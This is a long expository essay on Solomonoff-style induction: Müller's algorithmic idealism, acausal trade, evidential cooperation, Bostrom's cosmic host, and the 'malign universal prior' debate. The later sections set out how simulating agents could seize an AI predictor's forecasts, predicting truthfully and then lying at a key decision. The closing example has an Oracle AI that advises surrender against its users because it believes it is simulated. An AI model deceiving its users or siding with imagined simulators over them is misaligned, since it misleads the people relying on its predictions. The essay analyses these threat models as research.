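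The guaranteed minimum probability is about one in a million for a law of 20 bits and about one in a trillion for a law of 40 bits. When convergence happens, the observer can predict his future by imagining a computation that follows μ and contains him. Müller identifies this computation with the external world. It starts from a short program and becomes more complicated as it runs, so an observer who reasons backwards will arrive at a simple beginning. Müller compares this beginning with the big bang, although the theorem implies nothing about heat or expansion.

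The theorem gives simpler laws a higher guaranteed minimum probability, but these minimums need not add up to one. Müller doesn't know whether an observer's chances are certain to converge to some computable law.

The postulates don't place two observers in the same world, so it takes a separate theorem to show when they share one. Suppose Alice's world contains a body she calls Bob. Her world's laws give probabilities for what happens in Bob's brain, and the prior gives probabilities for what Bob himself will experience. If Bob keeps gaining bits and never forgets any, the two sets of probabilities converge, so Alice and Bob share a world. But if Bob's state is much simpler than the description of Alice's world and his place in it, the two sets can differ greatly. Bob's own future will then probably not be the one that Alice sees his body go through. Müller first called such a body a "probabilistic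 zombie", then a "probabilistic changeling" because it still corresponds to some observer, though an improbable one.

Boltzmann brains are zombies in this sense. Müller's reasoning resembles the calculation for UDASSA. A random search is very unlikely to find your state, and a search designed to find it must already contain it. He concludes that cosmologists can't rule out a model of the universe merely because it contains too many Boltzmann brains.

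Müller argues that running a closed simulation, one that receives no information from outside, doesn't change the simulated observer's chances, because the program exists as a piece of mathematics whether or not anyone runs it. He infers that switching off such a simulation kills nobody, and even that running a simulation of torture no more harms anyone than watching a documentary about a war harms the soldiers. But if the programmers intervene or talk to the simulated person, their choices do affect her chances, and they can harm her.

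UDASSA leads to nearly the same result for simple closed simulations. If the simulation's program takes 300 bits and finding the mind in it takes 100, running the program directly gives the mind a weight of 2<sup>−400</sup>. Reaching the mind through our world takes 400 bits for the world, 300 for the computer and 100 for the mind, so building the simulation adds only 2<sup>−800</sup>. Anyone who can't believe that torture on a computer could be harmless has equal reason to doubt both theories.

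Death and forgetting are also problems for Müller's postulates. Every state has a successor, so an observer's experience never ends. In one of his examples, a meteorite has a 99 per cent chance of killing Bob in Alice's world, but Bob's own experience continues either way. Each new state also contains all of the previous one, so observers never forget anything. Müller regards this lack of forgetting as a defect and warns that it is probably why Bob survives with his memories intact. It also prevents the theory from representing the Sleeping Beauty problem, which depends on memory loss.

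The theory also gives no answer to whether the probability in Dai's puzzle about the two copyings is 1/2 or 1/3. Müller concedes that, after a finite record, a suitable universal machine can give the next bit almost any probability. Only the long-run results hold on every machine.

In his 2024 paper, Müller presents these ideas as one version of a broader framework, algorithmic idealism. It has two postulates: an observer at a given moment is only an abstract pattern, and a universal method of induction determines which pattern comes next. The model with growing strings of bits is a first attempt, and he is working on one that allows forgetting. In one possible version, an observer would wander forever among all possible patterns, seeming to live in one lawful world until a great loss of memory ended it, and then in another. Müller has not yet proved that lawful worlds would still emerge.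 *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) calls the approach an active research programme and mentions a collaboration in which realists and idealists are examining whether it is coherent. Its revised text withdraws some stronger claims made in the first version.

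## Predicting worlds that cannot be observed

So far the reasoner has used the prior to predict his own observations and work out where he is. He could also use the weights to estimate what happens in worlds he will never see, such as which civilisations arise there and what they want. This would take far more computing power than anyone has, so writers on the subject usually imagine a superintelligence doing it, meaning a mind far more capable than any human's.

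### Why model worlds that are out of reach?

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped found Skype, thinks that superintelligences would want to talk to one another. Tallinn (2012) points out in *Why Now?* that light-speed signals are slow for a fast mind, travel wastes energy, and no signal can pass between distant parts of a multiverse. But if a distant mind is a computation, anyone who runs the same computation locally can have the same conversation with the copy as they would with the original. Other writers want to use such models for trade, or to discover rules that most powerful civilisations accept.

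The reasoner can predict a distant region of our own universe by starting from laws that he has tested here, but for a universe with different laws he has only a prior over laws to start from.

He also has to assume that many worlds exist. If only one exists, the weights express his uncertainty about which one it is, and his observations rule out the worlds that don't contain him, along with everyone in them. If many exist, he can treat a world's weight as a measure of how much it exists or how much he should care about it.

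Predictions about worlds that cannot be observed will never be tested. The theorems about convergence and bounded losses assume that data keeps arriving, so they don't guarantee that these predictions are accurate. Without data from these worlds, errors caused by a poor choice of reference machine also go uncorrected.

### From world programs to a tally

The blogger Scott Alexander outlines the method in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), where superintelligences model the simplest universes and work out what each contains. In more detail, the reasoner would have to do the following:

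1. List world programs up to some maximum length, starting with the shortest.
2. Run each program, or work out mathematically what it would do.
3. Search the results for places where life arises and develops technology.
4. Record what the inhabitants value, what resources they control and how they make the decisions that interest him.
5. Multiply each entry by the weight of its world program and, for some purposes, by the resources involved, then add up the entries.

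Suppose only three programs produce civilisations, and the reasoner wants to know how much support there is for protecting all sentient beings. The figures are illustrative.

| World | Program length | Relative weight | Resources controlled | Share controlled by protectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 300 bits | 8 | 1 | 90% |
| Q | 302 bits | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| R | 303 bits | 1 | 4 | 50% |

If he weights the worlds by simplicity alone, protectors have 74 per cent of the total. If he also weights them by resources, the figure drops to 41 per cent, because world Q is rich and mostly indifferent. Resources matter for trade, since a civilisation without any has nothing to offer. They matter less if he is treating the inhabitants' opinions as evidence about morality. (In an infinite world the resources may also be infinite, and he would have to use densities or pointers instead.)

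Step 4 requires knowing which parties can be helped, as well as what they value. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives two examples of parties we can't help. One is a species that cares only about its own members and could not survive under our physics. The other is a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who want only new theorems and would probably find any we could prove before we did. A reasoner looking for partners should leave both out of the tally.

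### Humanity as a sample of one

Nobody can yet carry out these steps, so anyone who wants an estimate has to start from the one civilisation we know. Oesterheld suggests studying human values and the processes that produce values, such as biological and cultural evolution. He would combine the two by taking a value found on Earth and asking whether evolution would tend to produce it elsewhere. Care for one's offspring probably passes this test, but religious rules often don't. Oesterheld notes that if history had gone slightly differently, the Bible might have required fasting during Ramadan.

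Oesterheld also cites research by Paul Bain and colleagues, who asked participants how policies such as legalising marijuana would change society by 2050. Their support for a policy depended mainly on whether they expected people to become more caring and moral, and much less on the effects they expected on crime or technology. Oesterheld treats this as tentative evidence of what people want for distant civilisations.

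A single case is weak evidence even without any bias. By Laplace's rule, finding a trait in the only civilisation observed raises the chance that the next one has it from 1/2 to 2/3. For some traits, even this increase is too large. For example, only a curious civilisation would ask about other worlds, so human curiosity is no evidence of how common curiosity is among civilisations.

Humans are also at an early stage. Most resources may belong to superintelligences, whose values could differ from those of the species that built them. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of notes on Alexander's essay, suggests that most civilisations may fail to give their machines the values they intended. The tally would then consist mostly of goals that looked good to programmers but were not what they really wanted.

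### Cooperation between parties who never meet

Alexander would use the models for acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate still cooperate because each can predict the other. In one of his examples, one superintelligence wants to protect sentient beings and another, in a different universe, wants paperclips. The one that wants paperclips spares a small civilisation in its own universe, and in return the other turns an uninhabited star into paperclips.

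Alexander argues that merging values would be more efficient than negotiating every trade. Instead of fighting a war that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the other a 40 per cent chance, two powers could both adopt a 60–40 mixture of their goals. Across the multiverse, every superintelligence would adopt a compromise among the values of all those willing to join. He suggests that they might give weak members equal weight, since any of them could have turned out to be the weak one. They would then maximise the total utility of all members, which he identifies with the moral law. He published the essay on April Fools' Day, during Passover, and presented it as speculation.

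Whether the compromise would resemble human morality depends on what the tally contains, and according to Issawiki, the result would probably look mostly alien. Some superintelligences might never join, according to its notes. One that considers only the causal effects of its actions has no reason to redesign itself to trade with worlds it can't affect. Others might make agreements in pairs and ignore the rest.

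Oesterheld's version needs no simulations. He adapts a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people each choose by letter whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives each of the other players $2, and defecting gives the defector $5. Each player receives $38 if everybody cooperates and $5 if everybody defects. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by defecting. But if all twenty think alike, one player's decision to cooperate is strong evidence that the others will too.

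Oesterheld argues that people in separate worlds are in a similar position, provided that some of them reason alike and care about what happens elsewhere. This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The post *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* contrasts it with the usual form of acausal trade, in which you want to check that the other party is cooperating. In evidential cooperation you don't need to check, but you still need to know roughly what the others value.

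Suppose you can gain one unit for your own goals or give 100 units to someone else's, and a distant counterpart faces the same choice. By Oesterheld's reasoning, you should be generous if doing so raises the probability that your counterpart is generous by more than one percentage point. This condition may be harder to meet than it looks. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, thinks people's decisions may be much more strongly correlated with those of people who share their values than with anyone else's. If they are correlated only with those people, then when you give up a unit, your allies do too, and nobody repays any of you.

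### The norms of a cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, focuses more on rules than on bargains. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. The host might consist of superintelligences, advanced civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or even gods. He thinks a host probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and partly because we may be in a simulation.

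The members of such a host might share norms because their values converged as they developed, or because each chose how to act by modelling the others. Bostrom thinks we would have prudential and moral reasons to respect these norms. He compares us to a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment where everyone else has asked to keep the window open. He concludes that any superintelligence humans build should be a good "cosmic citizen", cooperative and modest in its demands.

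Unless the host sends us a message, our own moral thinking may be our only access to its moral opinions. Bostrom suggests imagining how a disinterested observer, or a species with a different evolutionary history, would see a question. A superintelligence could do better by modelling actual cases.

Even with a perfect model, the reasoner would still have to decide how to weight the members. Bostrom mentions giving one vote to each person, to each civilisation or to each joule of free energy, and warns against simply picking the scheme that seems fairest to us. But if the norms are supposed to determine the weighting, the procedure is circular, because the reasoner needs a weighting to work out the norms. The reasoner could look for a weighting that the members it favours would endorse, but several weightings might pass that test.

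### What remaining uncertainty costs

The procedure is much better at estimating frequencies than at establishing facts about one world. Suppose the reasoner models 10,000 civilisations, chosen at random in proportion to their weights, and 3,000 of them keep their agreements. He can then put the overall share at 30 per cent, give or take about one percentage point, however many civilisations exist. But he can't tell whether a particular species survived a particular war, because the same laws produce histories with either outcome.

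This matters to anyone who hopes for help from another world. Suppose a distant benefactor wants to reward one civilisation, but 2<sup>60</sup> (about 10<sup>18</sup>) equally weighted candidates fit everything he knows about it. If he divides his attention or payment equally among them, each gets 2<sup>−60</sup> of the total.

Each candidate can still get a substantial share if the total is large enough. If he sets aside a hundred billion galaxies, each with a hundred billion stars like the Sun, every candidate gets about 8,700 stars. With 100 bits of uncertainty, each gets about a fifth of the Moon's mass, and with 200 bits, 12 micrograms. Every 50/50 event whose outcome he doesn't know adds another bit, so a thousand of them would make each share worthless.

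How much he wastes depends on how many of the candidates exist. If they all exist, every share reaches somebody, and a civilisation that receives tiny shares from 2<sup>60</sup> benefactors may do as well as if one of them had found it. If only one exists, nearly everything he gives is wasted.

Evidential cooperation avoids much of the problem because, as Oesterheld points out, a benefactor only needs to benefit many cooperators and doesn't have to know which ones. How well this works depends on how values are distributed. If they vary smoothly, a benefactor who misjudges one species' values will probably satisfy another's. If they form tight clusters with gaps between them, a small mistake may produce something nobody wants.

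Uncertainty also matters less when each guess takes few resources. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom 2014) proposes building an AI that wants distant superintelligences to create a particular small data file, called a cookie. They would create it in exchange for influence over the AI. They wouldn't need to know exactly which file it wants, because a superintelligence could easily make a septillion (10<sup>24</sup>) different ones. That would cover 2<sup>60</sup> possibilities almost a million times over, but only about one in a million of 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities.

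The distant parties also wouldn't need to know anything about individual humans, since they could use their influence to get the local AI to help its own residents. In Bostrom's example, the AI mainly wants to make paperclips, but its utility also rises by 0.1% if 1% of distant AIs build the file. With 10<sup>11</sup> galaxies, it would give up nearly a hundred million of them for that. (Bostrom says a billion, which is ten times what his formula gives.) If a millionth of this went to human-friendly purposes, people would get about a hundred galaxies.

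### Cost, chaos and chance

Simulating whole universes may require an infeasible amount of computation (see the section on limited computation). Tallinn suggests reducing the amount by computing shared history only once. The simulator runs one history to the end, returns to a slightly earlier point, changes something and runs it forward again. Suppose a thousand histories are identical for the first 99 per cent of their length. Simulating each one separately would take 1,000 full runs, but computing the shared part once reduces the total to the equivalent of about eleven. Worlds with different laws have no shared history, so this method does not reduce the computation needed to compare them.

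The reasoner can also take samples, or use rough models of stars and planets instead of tracking every particle. But if he examines only the worlds he has enough computing power to model, he is in effect using a prior that penalises slow programs. He might miss the worlds that contain the most powerful civilisations, since their histories may take the most computation.

Chaos also limits prediction. If a small error in a simulated weather system doubles every day, predicting one more year requires 365 more bits of precision in the starting state. When the laws involve chance, even a perfect description of the starting state leaves many possible histories.

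Both problems impair predictions of particular events far more than predictions of frequencies. Similarly, the proportion of heads in a million coin tosses is predictable even though each toss is not. The problems affect frequencies mainly when a few early accidents determine the values of an entire world. The reasoner would then have to sample many independent histories of that world, because all the civilisations within one history would be shaped by the same accidents.

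### Predicting someone who is predicting you

A model of a distant trader has to include the trader's model of you. If you both run complete simulations of each other, neither computer ever finishes, because your simulation contains the trader's simulation of you, which contains your simulation of the trader, and so on without end.

They can avoid this by using proofs. Suppose each of two programs can read the other's code, and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that, given enough time to search, both will find a proof and cooperate, without either having to run the other. However, each program must know the other's code, or at least enough about how it decides.

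Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that Alexander's kind of trade fails whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. He reasons that a perfect simulation is a real universe because it is qualitatively identical to one, and Alexander assumes that real universes can't communicate with each other. A trader has to observe its simulation, which Heinen counts as communication, so he concludes that trade through perfect simulations is impossible.

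The weak step is inferring "unable to communicate" from "identical". No causal path connects the trader to the distant universe, but one does connect him to a simulation on his own computer, however closely its contents match the original. Two people who have never met can both calculate the thousandth digit of π and know that they have the same answer without exchanging a message. Heinen adds that watching the simulation changes the host, which then departs from its original path. This is a difficulty if the other party's simulation leaves out the watching. Including it leads back to the endless nesting, and the parties then need proofs or some other shortcut.

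Heinen objects that a slight error in a simulation will grow until the simulation and the original are out of step, and that neither party can detect this. That would defeat a plan to follow the other party's every move, but a bargain may depend only on a stable disposition, such as a willingness to help anyone who would do the same. Times in different universes may not be comparable, according to Issawiki, but a standing policy doesn't require the two sides to act at the same time.

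Imperfect predictions can also be useful. Suppose that helping costs you 1 unit, and that a distant party gives you 10 if it predicts that you will help. If its predictions are right 60 per cent of the time, those who help get an average of 6 − 1 = 5, while those who refuse get 4. With these payoffs, helping is better whenever the accuracy is above 55 per cent.

Heinen's last point against imperfect simulations is harder to answer. A simpler mind can't simulate a more complex one without falling behind, so he thinks the traders would need a ceiling on complexity, and they couldn't agree on one without already being able to trade. The stronger trader doesn't need a ceiling, because it can predict the weaker one. The weaker trader has to reason in general terms, as a chess beginner can predict that a grandmaster will beat him without predicting the moves. But the beginner knows from experience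 that grandmasters win and can see the result of the game, while a weak trader can never observe whether powerful strangers in other worlds keep their bargains.

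## Whether agents inside the hypotheses could steer the predictions

A reasoner who models distant civilisations may also have to consider civilisations that model him. In 2016 Christiano argued that some of them could control what the universal prior predicts, even for ordinary data such as pictures from a camera. Their worlds are among the hypotheses that the prior weighs, so what they do is part of what those hypotheses predict, and no signal has to pass between worlds. He concluded that the prior may be "malign". *Malign Prior Arguments*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten related posts written between June 2018 and April 2025.

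### Christiano's argument

Christiano imagines that people build a camera for an AI and record its output as a string of bits. Before making decisions with a lot of money at stake, they use the universal prior to predict the next bits. The obvious program for this record generates our world and then finds the camera in it. The part that finds the camera, called the pointer, is long because it has to specify both where the camera is and how it turns light into bits.

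A different program might generate a simpler world and read its output from an easily described place in it. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a bit every hour, 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Anyone who could move the iron would control what that program prints, and so a very small part of the universal prior.

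The argument has six premises:

1. Some short world programs generate worlds in which agents with preferences evolve.
2. Some of these agents want influence over reasoners elsewhere who use the universal prior, and will spend resources to get it.
3. They can work out how a short program would probably read output from their world, and can control what it reads.
4. They can work out which streams of observations those reasoners use for important decisions, and can reproduce the streams accurately.
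5. Reaching our camera's record in this way takes fewer bits than generating our world and pointing to the camera.
6. Once their version has most of the weight, the agents can depart from the truth at a moment of their choosing.

If all six are true, the prior's prediction at that moment will be whatever the agents want.

Christiano thinks specifying the agents takes few bits. He guesses that a Turing machine with two to four internal states could run a world hospitable to life, and that life would eventually control most of such a world. If only one civilisation in 1,000 tried to influence the prior, specifying one that did would take about ten more bits. He finds it plausible that programs controlled by agents have more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight of all programs that do anything interesting. Those fractions correspond to 20 and 30 bits.

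Describing our camera's data by way of another world could save bits because the agents there choose what to copy. A direct pointer to our camera has to distinguish it from every other place in our world, including the insides of stars. The agents ignore nearly all of those places and copy only streams that someone feeds into the universal prior before an important decision. Writers on the subject call this restriction the anthropic update.

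In the earlier illustration, our world takes 400 bits and the pointer to the camera 300, so the camera program has a weight of 2<sup>−700</sup>. Suppose the agents' program takes 100 bits: 60 to generate their world, 30 to read the output and 10 for their decision to try. Suppose also that the ordinary programs for all important streams, in all worlds, have a total weight of 2<sup>−300</sup>. If the agents copy each stream in proportion to its weight, ours gets a share of 2<sup>−700</sup>/2<sup>−300</sup>, or 2<sup>−400</sup>. Their version of our record then has a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup> × 2<sup>−400</sup> = 2<sup>−500</sup>, which is 2<sup>200</sup> times the weight of the camera program.

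The 700 bits cancel out of this comparison. If the agents' program has weight a, and the ordinary programs for important streams have total weight W, the agents' version of each of those streams has a/W times the weight of the ordinary version. The agents therefore control nearly all important predictions if a is larger than W, and hardly any if it is smaller.

According to Xu, the program contains a world whose inhabitants work out for themselves that they should be accurate first and lie later. On this view, the lie isn't written into the program, so it doesn't lengthen it, even though "predict correctly, then lie" is more complicated than "predict correctly".

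Xu also estimates the length of such a program. The shortest version of the Game of Life he found takes six bytes. He guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life could fit in a square of eight by eight cells, which takes eight bytes, and that specifying which cell to read, and how often, takes two more. The total is 16 bytes, which he widens to a range of 10 to 1,000. The eight-byte figure is the weakest part of the estimate, because a small pattern can grow forever without producing life.

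He compares this total with the megabyte or more of raw observations that he estimates a reasoner would have by the time the prior was used for something important. But the agents' program has to be shorter than the compressed record, and the camera program also compresses the record, perhaps to 700 bits. The agents' program therefore can't use the almost one million bytes that the raw length seems to leave for specifying agents who care about this particular decision.

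His analogy with python^10 is more convincing. Nearly all of the shortest programs in that language work by running ordinary Python code, so they would bypass any safety feature that python^10 had and Python lacked. Similarly, the shortest program for a record may work by simulating a world that nobody meant to consult.

### What the bound on losses allows

A reviewer of Xu's essay objected that agents who keep lying must lose their influence, because the universal prior is guaranteed, with enough data, to predict as well as the best program in any computable world.

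The guarantee limits the number of lies but allows some. If the camera program has 700 bits, the prior's total log loss can exceed that program's by at most 700 bits. A prediction that gives the truth a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds ten bits of loss, so the bound allows up to 70 such errors. Christiano replied that the agents could save these errors for important decisions where nobody learns the right answer in time to recover.

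The reviewer also noted that the guarantee assumes a computable world whose behaviour doesn't depend on the predictions. People who act on an exact universal prior don't live in such a world. The reviewer concluded that the agents are a symptom of a familiar general problem, which is that the theory handles predictors inside the world badly. The reviewer thought that solving this problem would probably remove the agents.

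### Can the agents find the readout?

About five years after Christiano's post, the AI researcher Michael Cohen objected that the inhabitants of a world can't know how a program turns that world into output. In his example, a Turing machine runs the world on its work tapes and writes its output on a separate tape. The machine never reads the output tape back, so nothing on it affects the world, and the inhabitants could discover every law of their physics and still have no evidence about the output. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine writes a 0 in the same situation.

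In his example, a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape can be in 80 situations. In each, it writes a 0, a 1 or nothing. That leaves 3<sup>80</sup> equally likely rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

Christiano accepts that the agents have to guess how they will be read, but replies that almost no way of reading our world reports what one particular camera sees, either. The possibility that 0s and 1s are swapped halves the agents' chance of being read correctly, but it also halves the camera's, so only the ratio between the two chances matters. He supposes that one readout in 2<sup>1000</sup> reports a given camera on Earth, while one in 2<sup>600</sup> reports the most energetic events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could arrange to carry a message. The agents would then have an advantage of 2<sup>400</sup>.

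If our world ran on the Game of Life, for example, the data on a hard drive would be a pattern spread over a vast number of cells and moving through the grid, so a program would need many instructions to extract it. The agents, by contrast, could display the same data in a single cell, one bit per time step. They could also use many channels at once, such as the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter or the region where their universe began.

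Cohen doubts that simple places are the right ones to control. If the agents' world program has a lot of weight, it is probably among the shortest programs for its output. A much simpler program could print what happens at a dull, isolated spot, so the output probably depends on complicated features of the agents' world, such as their society. Most of the inhabitants wouldn't let the few who want to steer the predictions change those features.

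This would be a good reason to expect ordinary output from a world nobody has tampered with. But the agents can put complicated data in a simple place, and then no simpler program would print it. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because the agents can't control a readout that starts before life evolves. A program could instead wait for a short trigger pattern at a chosen place and start reading when it appears. This makes the program some bits longer, but the camera program also has to specify when to start.

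Christiano is right that only the comparison matters, but his two fractions are invented, and nobody has calculated real ones. The camera also exists earlier in history than the agents' projects, in a world with fewer conspicuous things to find, which gives it an advantage that he acknowledges but considers small.

### The price of a lie

Cohen's next objection is that a world's inhabitants would have a strong motive not to lie in its output. Suppose they believe that someone is simulating their world because its output has matched some record so far. They should then expect the simulation to end when the output stops matching. A deliberate lie would destroy their world for a small chance of influencing another, so a policy of carrying on as normal would have far more support.

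Christiano replies that nobody has to run these worlds. The user of the prior might only reason about what short programs would print, in which case a wrong prediction does not end any world and only lowers the program's weight in the user's calculation. He is also considering worlds that have not begun their output, and so have no record of successful predictions to protect.

The drawback of this reply is that if nobody runs the agents' world, their choice can affect the user only through the user's reasoning about what they would choose. Christiano accepts that some agents may not regard this as a reason to act. The fewer agents who do, the smaller their share of the prior, and the argument fails if none do.

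Christiano and Cohen also disagree about how small a penalty the agents could incur by trying. Christiano suggests that a civilisation could make the attempt with a probability of one per cent, for a penalty of only about seven bits. Cohen answers that rational agents don't randomise such choices, because a mixture of two policies can't be worth more than the better one.

That is true when value is proportional to weight, but influence isn't proportional to weight. If the agents' version outweighs the camera program by 1,000 to 1, they control 99.9 per cent of the prediction. If they act in only half of the cases, the odds fall to 500 to 1 and they still control 99.8 per cent. If they act in one case in a hundred, the odds are 10 to 1 and they control about 91 per cent. Xu uses the same idea to answer the objection that rival civilisations would cancel one another out. A hundred of them could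 each act with a probability of one per cent, so that each gets a hundredth of the influence on average.

### The same shortcut without agents

In the third objection, Cohen accepts that the anthropic update saves bits but denies that making it requires agents. "Choose a stream that someone is using with the universal prior for an important decision" is a fairly simple instruction. A program without agents could carry it out directly and save the same number of bits, and it would contain nothing with a motive to make later predictions false. Cohen estimated how many bits each approach needs.

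| What the program has to specify | Best guess (bits) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not begun before they evolve | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a readout correctly and control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important streams | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to lie later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents' program | 96 | |
| Program that selects important streams without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

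On these figures, the program without agents has 2<sup>66</sup> times the weight of the program with them, so the agents have almost no effect on the prior's predictions. During the exchange, Cohen lowered his guess for the readout from 40 bits to 25, which reduces the ratio to 2<sup>51</sup>.

Christiano had anticipated the objection in 2016. To select important streams, a program must contain a description of the universal prior, and he argued that describing even a simple language within itself takes more bits than describing the simplest worlds. Cohen doubts this, because worlds that evolve life can also run any computation, so simple computations should arise in them about as readily as life does.

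Christiano later added that agents could probably supply something easier to look for than whatever the program without agents looks for. For example, a program could scan many worlds for a conspicuous artificial pattern and print the message it finds there. Recognising such a pattern might take fewer bits than recognising an important decision. Cohen's first impression was that the two searches differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

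The last two steps in the agents' program, at 15 and 5 bits, imply that only one civilisation in a million would try to steer the predictions. Christiano finds this surprisingly low but not indefensible. The dispute therefore depends on several guesses that total a few dozen bits. Translators between reasonable reference machines can be longer than that, so the choice of machine might determine whether the agents succeed.

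### Simulating a world that contains your own

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic difficulty in 2024. The agents live in a computable world, and no program can compute the universal prior, so they can't simulate an exact user of the prior or calculate what that user would conclude. At best they can simulate people who use a computable approximation.

But practical approximations favour fast programs, as the speed prior does. A program that evolves a civilisation, which then simulates other universes to predict one camera, is extremely slow. So nostalgebraist argues that the agents can't reason about the exact prior well enough to benefit from their influence over it, and that they have no influence over the practical approximations, which they can reason about.

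The agents also face a problem of self-reference if they simulate a world in which someone runs an approximation of the prior. They can have influence only if that approximation runs the program for their own world. Their simulation then contains a copy of their world, which contains another simulation, and so on without end, as when two traders simulate each other. Each level runs more slowly than the one outside it, because each simulation also has to compute stars and other irrelevant things.

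The inner copy of the agents' world therefore never catches up with the original. Suppose the agents start the simulation when their world is 10 billion years old, and the copy runs at a thousandth of normal speed. When their world is 20 billion years old, the copy will be 10 million years old. If the simulated user reads a message that their world produces in year 15 billion, the agents won't see this until about 15 trillion years after they started the simulation, long after they could have chosen the message.

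One reader answered that control needs much less than a full simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess which signs of competence a government will look for and exploit them, without simulating the government or his nine colleagues. The agents might similarly work out which kinds of civilisation use the prior, what they use it for and how they respond to its predictions.

In response, nostalgebraist questioned whether the errors in such guesses would stay small. A theory of airflow over a wing gets the large-scale forces wrong if it leaves out the thin layer of air next to the surface, which behaves differently from the rest. An approximation of the prior contains agents who use a cruder approximation, which contains agents who use a still cruder one, and nobody has shown that this series converges. The reader replied that chess programs can play well even if they treat all moves beyond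 a certain depth as random.

The panel of experts is a good reply to half of the difficulty, since general knowledge might be enough to choose a useful lie. But before lying, the agents must reproduce our camera's record bit by bit. General knowledge of civilisations can't supply the exact pattern of light on a sensor, so the agents need a detailed simulation of our world up to the moment when someone consults the prior.

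In 2022, Charlie Steiner described how this might work. The agents simulate the other world only until its inhabitants are about to consult the prior for the first time. They then copy the record so far into their own world and add the continuation they want. Up to that moment nobody in the simulated world has run the prior, so the simulation doesn't have to contain the agents' own world.

For later consultations, the agents can simulate what follows each possible answer. Each bit of the answer adds one bit to the description of the right case and one bit to the camera program, because no program can calculate the answers of an uncomputable device. Steiner's method therefore avoids the endless nesting, provided that the other world is computable apart from the device that calculates the prior.

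Another objection from nostalgebraist is that agents may have no good reason to manipulate the predictions. If everyone lives in a computable world and uses some version of the prior to find out which, every potential manipulator is also a potential victim. Manipulation uses up resources and makes everyone's predictions worse. Since these reasoners think alike, each can conclude that nobody will do it, much as players in Hofstadter's game conclude that everybody will cooperate. The prior would then be safe to use. But the argument applies only among reasoners who think alike, so anyone who uses the prior naively remains a tempting target.

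### Dai's comparison and Wyeth's conditions

Wyeth long thought that the argument had to be wrong. He reasoned that if the prior assigns a high probability to being in someone's simulation, then that is the correct conclusion from the evidence, and we should take it seriously too. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he partly gives up this view. The prior assigns a low probability to its data reaching a thinking thing rather than a dust cloud, but this outcome is much more likely in a world full of agents who simulate only decision-makers.

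He calls our world Predictoria and the other one Adversaria. In the comment he quotes, Dai assumes that the two worlds have the same laws but different starting conditions. Adversaria's inhabitants build physical reconstructions of Predictoria, with hidden machines that can intervene at crucial events. Suppose, for illustration, that the laws take 300 bits, each set of starting conditions takes 100, and a pointer to the camera, or to its counterpart in a reconstruction, takes 300. Each hypothesis then takes 700 bits. Adversaria's technology adds nothing to the total because it develops from the starting conditions without further instructions.

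Dai then supposes that Adversaria runs a trillion reconstructions, which together would far outweigh the original. Wyeth replies that a trillion reconstructions don't get a trillion times the weight of one, since a pointer generally needs more bits to single out one of many.

He also thinks that a successful Adversaria would have to meet many conditions at once:

- Its program must be short.
- Intelligent life must evolve there, because a program that contained a definition of intelligence could use it to find the camera directly.
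- Life must probably evolve fairly early, since a pointer to a very late time may be long.
- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other worlds, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They must have enough computing power for the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with similar worlds, although none of them can compute the universal prior and they may find it hard to reason about one another.

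Predictoria must be computable and should preferably be simple. Its inhabitants must also be able to work out, at least roughly, what Adversaria's inhabitants want.

Even if all this holds, the threat should fade. A simulation in which nobody ever intervenes makes the same predictions as the real world, so only those that depart from it are dangerous, and they stop matching the record once they do. Dai suggests that the simulators could get around this by stopping each simulation soon after an intervention and starting another from a version of history in which none has occurred, so that there are always fresh simulations that match the record so far.

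Wyeth answers that each of these hypotheses must also specify the moment of intervention, and few moments have short descriptions. Fewer than 1,024 moments have descriptions shorter than ten bits. Those moments make up at most about a thousandth of the first million and a millionth of the first billion.

The weights for all moments have a finite sum, so the total left for later moments shrinks towards zero. Suppose that Adversaria starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour, and that a fraction 1/(n(n + 1)) of its weight is on an intervention at the nth pivotal moment. After N pivotal moments without an intervention, 1/(N + 1) of its weight is left. The odds are therefore even after 999 moments, and the chance of an intervention at the next one is about one in 2,000.

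This argument gives no protection early on, when the odds still favour Adversaria. Wyeth acknowledges that the odds could decline slowly, and that fear of an intervention might influence Predictoria for many years, especially around important events. He concludes that the argument for a malign prior isn't obviously logically flawed, but he guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

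### Three views of where the fault lies

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the argument hardly depends on the universal prior. He imagines an Oracle, a superintelligence that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humanity asks it whether the president will be satisfied in ten years if the country goes to war with some aliens, and whether the president will be satisfied if it gives in to their demands. War would normally be the better choice. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle takes few resources, so it is probably in a simulation. The most likely simulators have values closer to the aliens', and would show it a satisfied president only if it advised surrender. It therefore predicts that surrender will turn out well.

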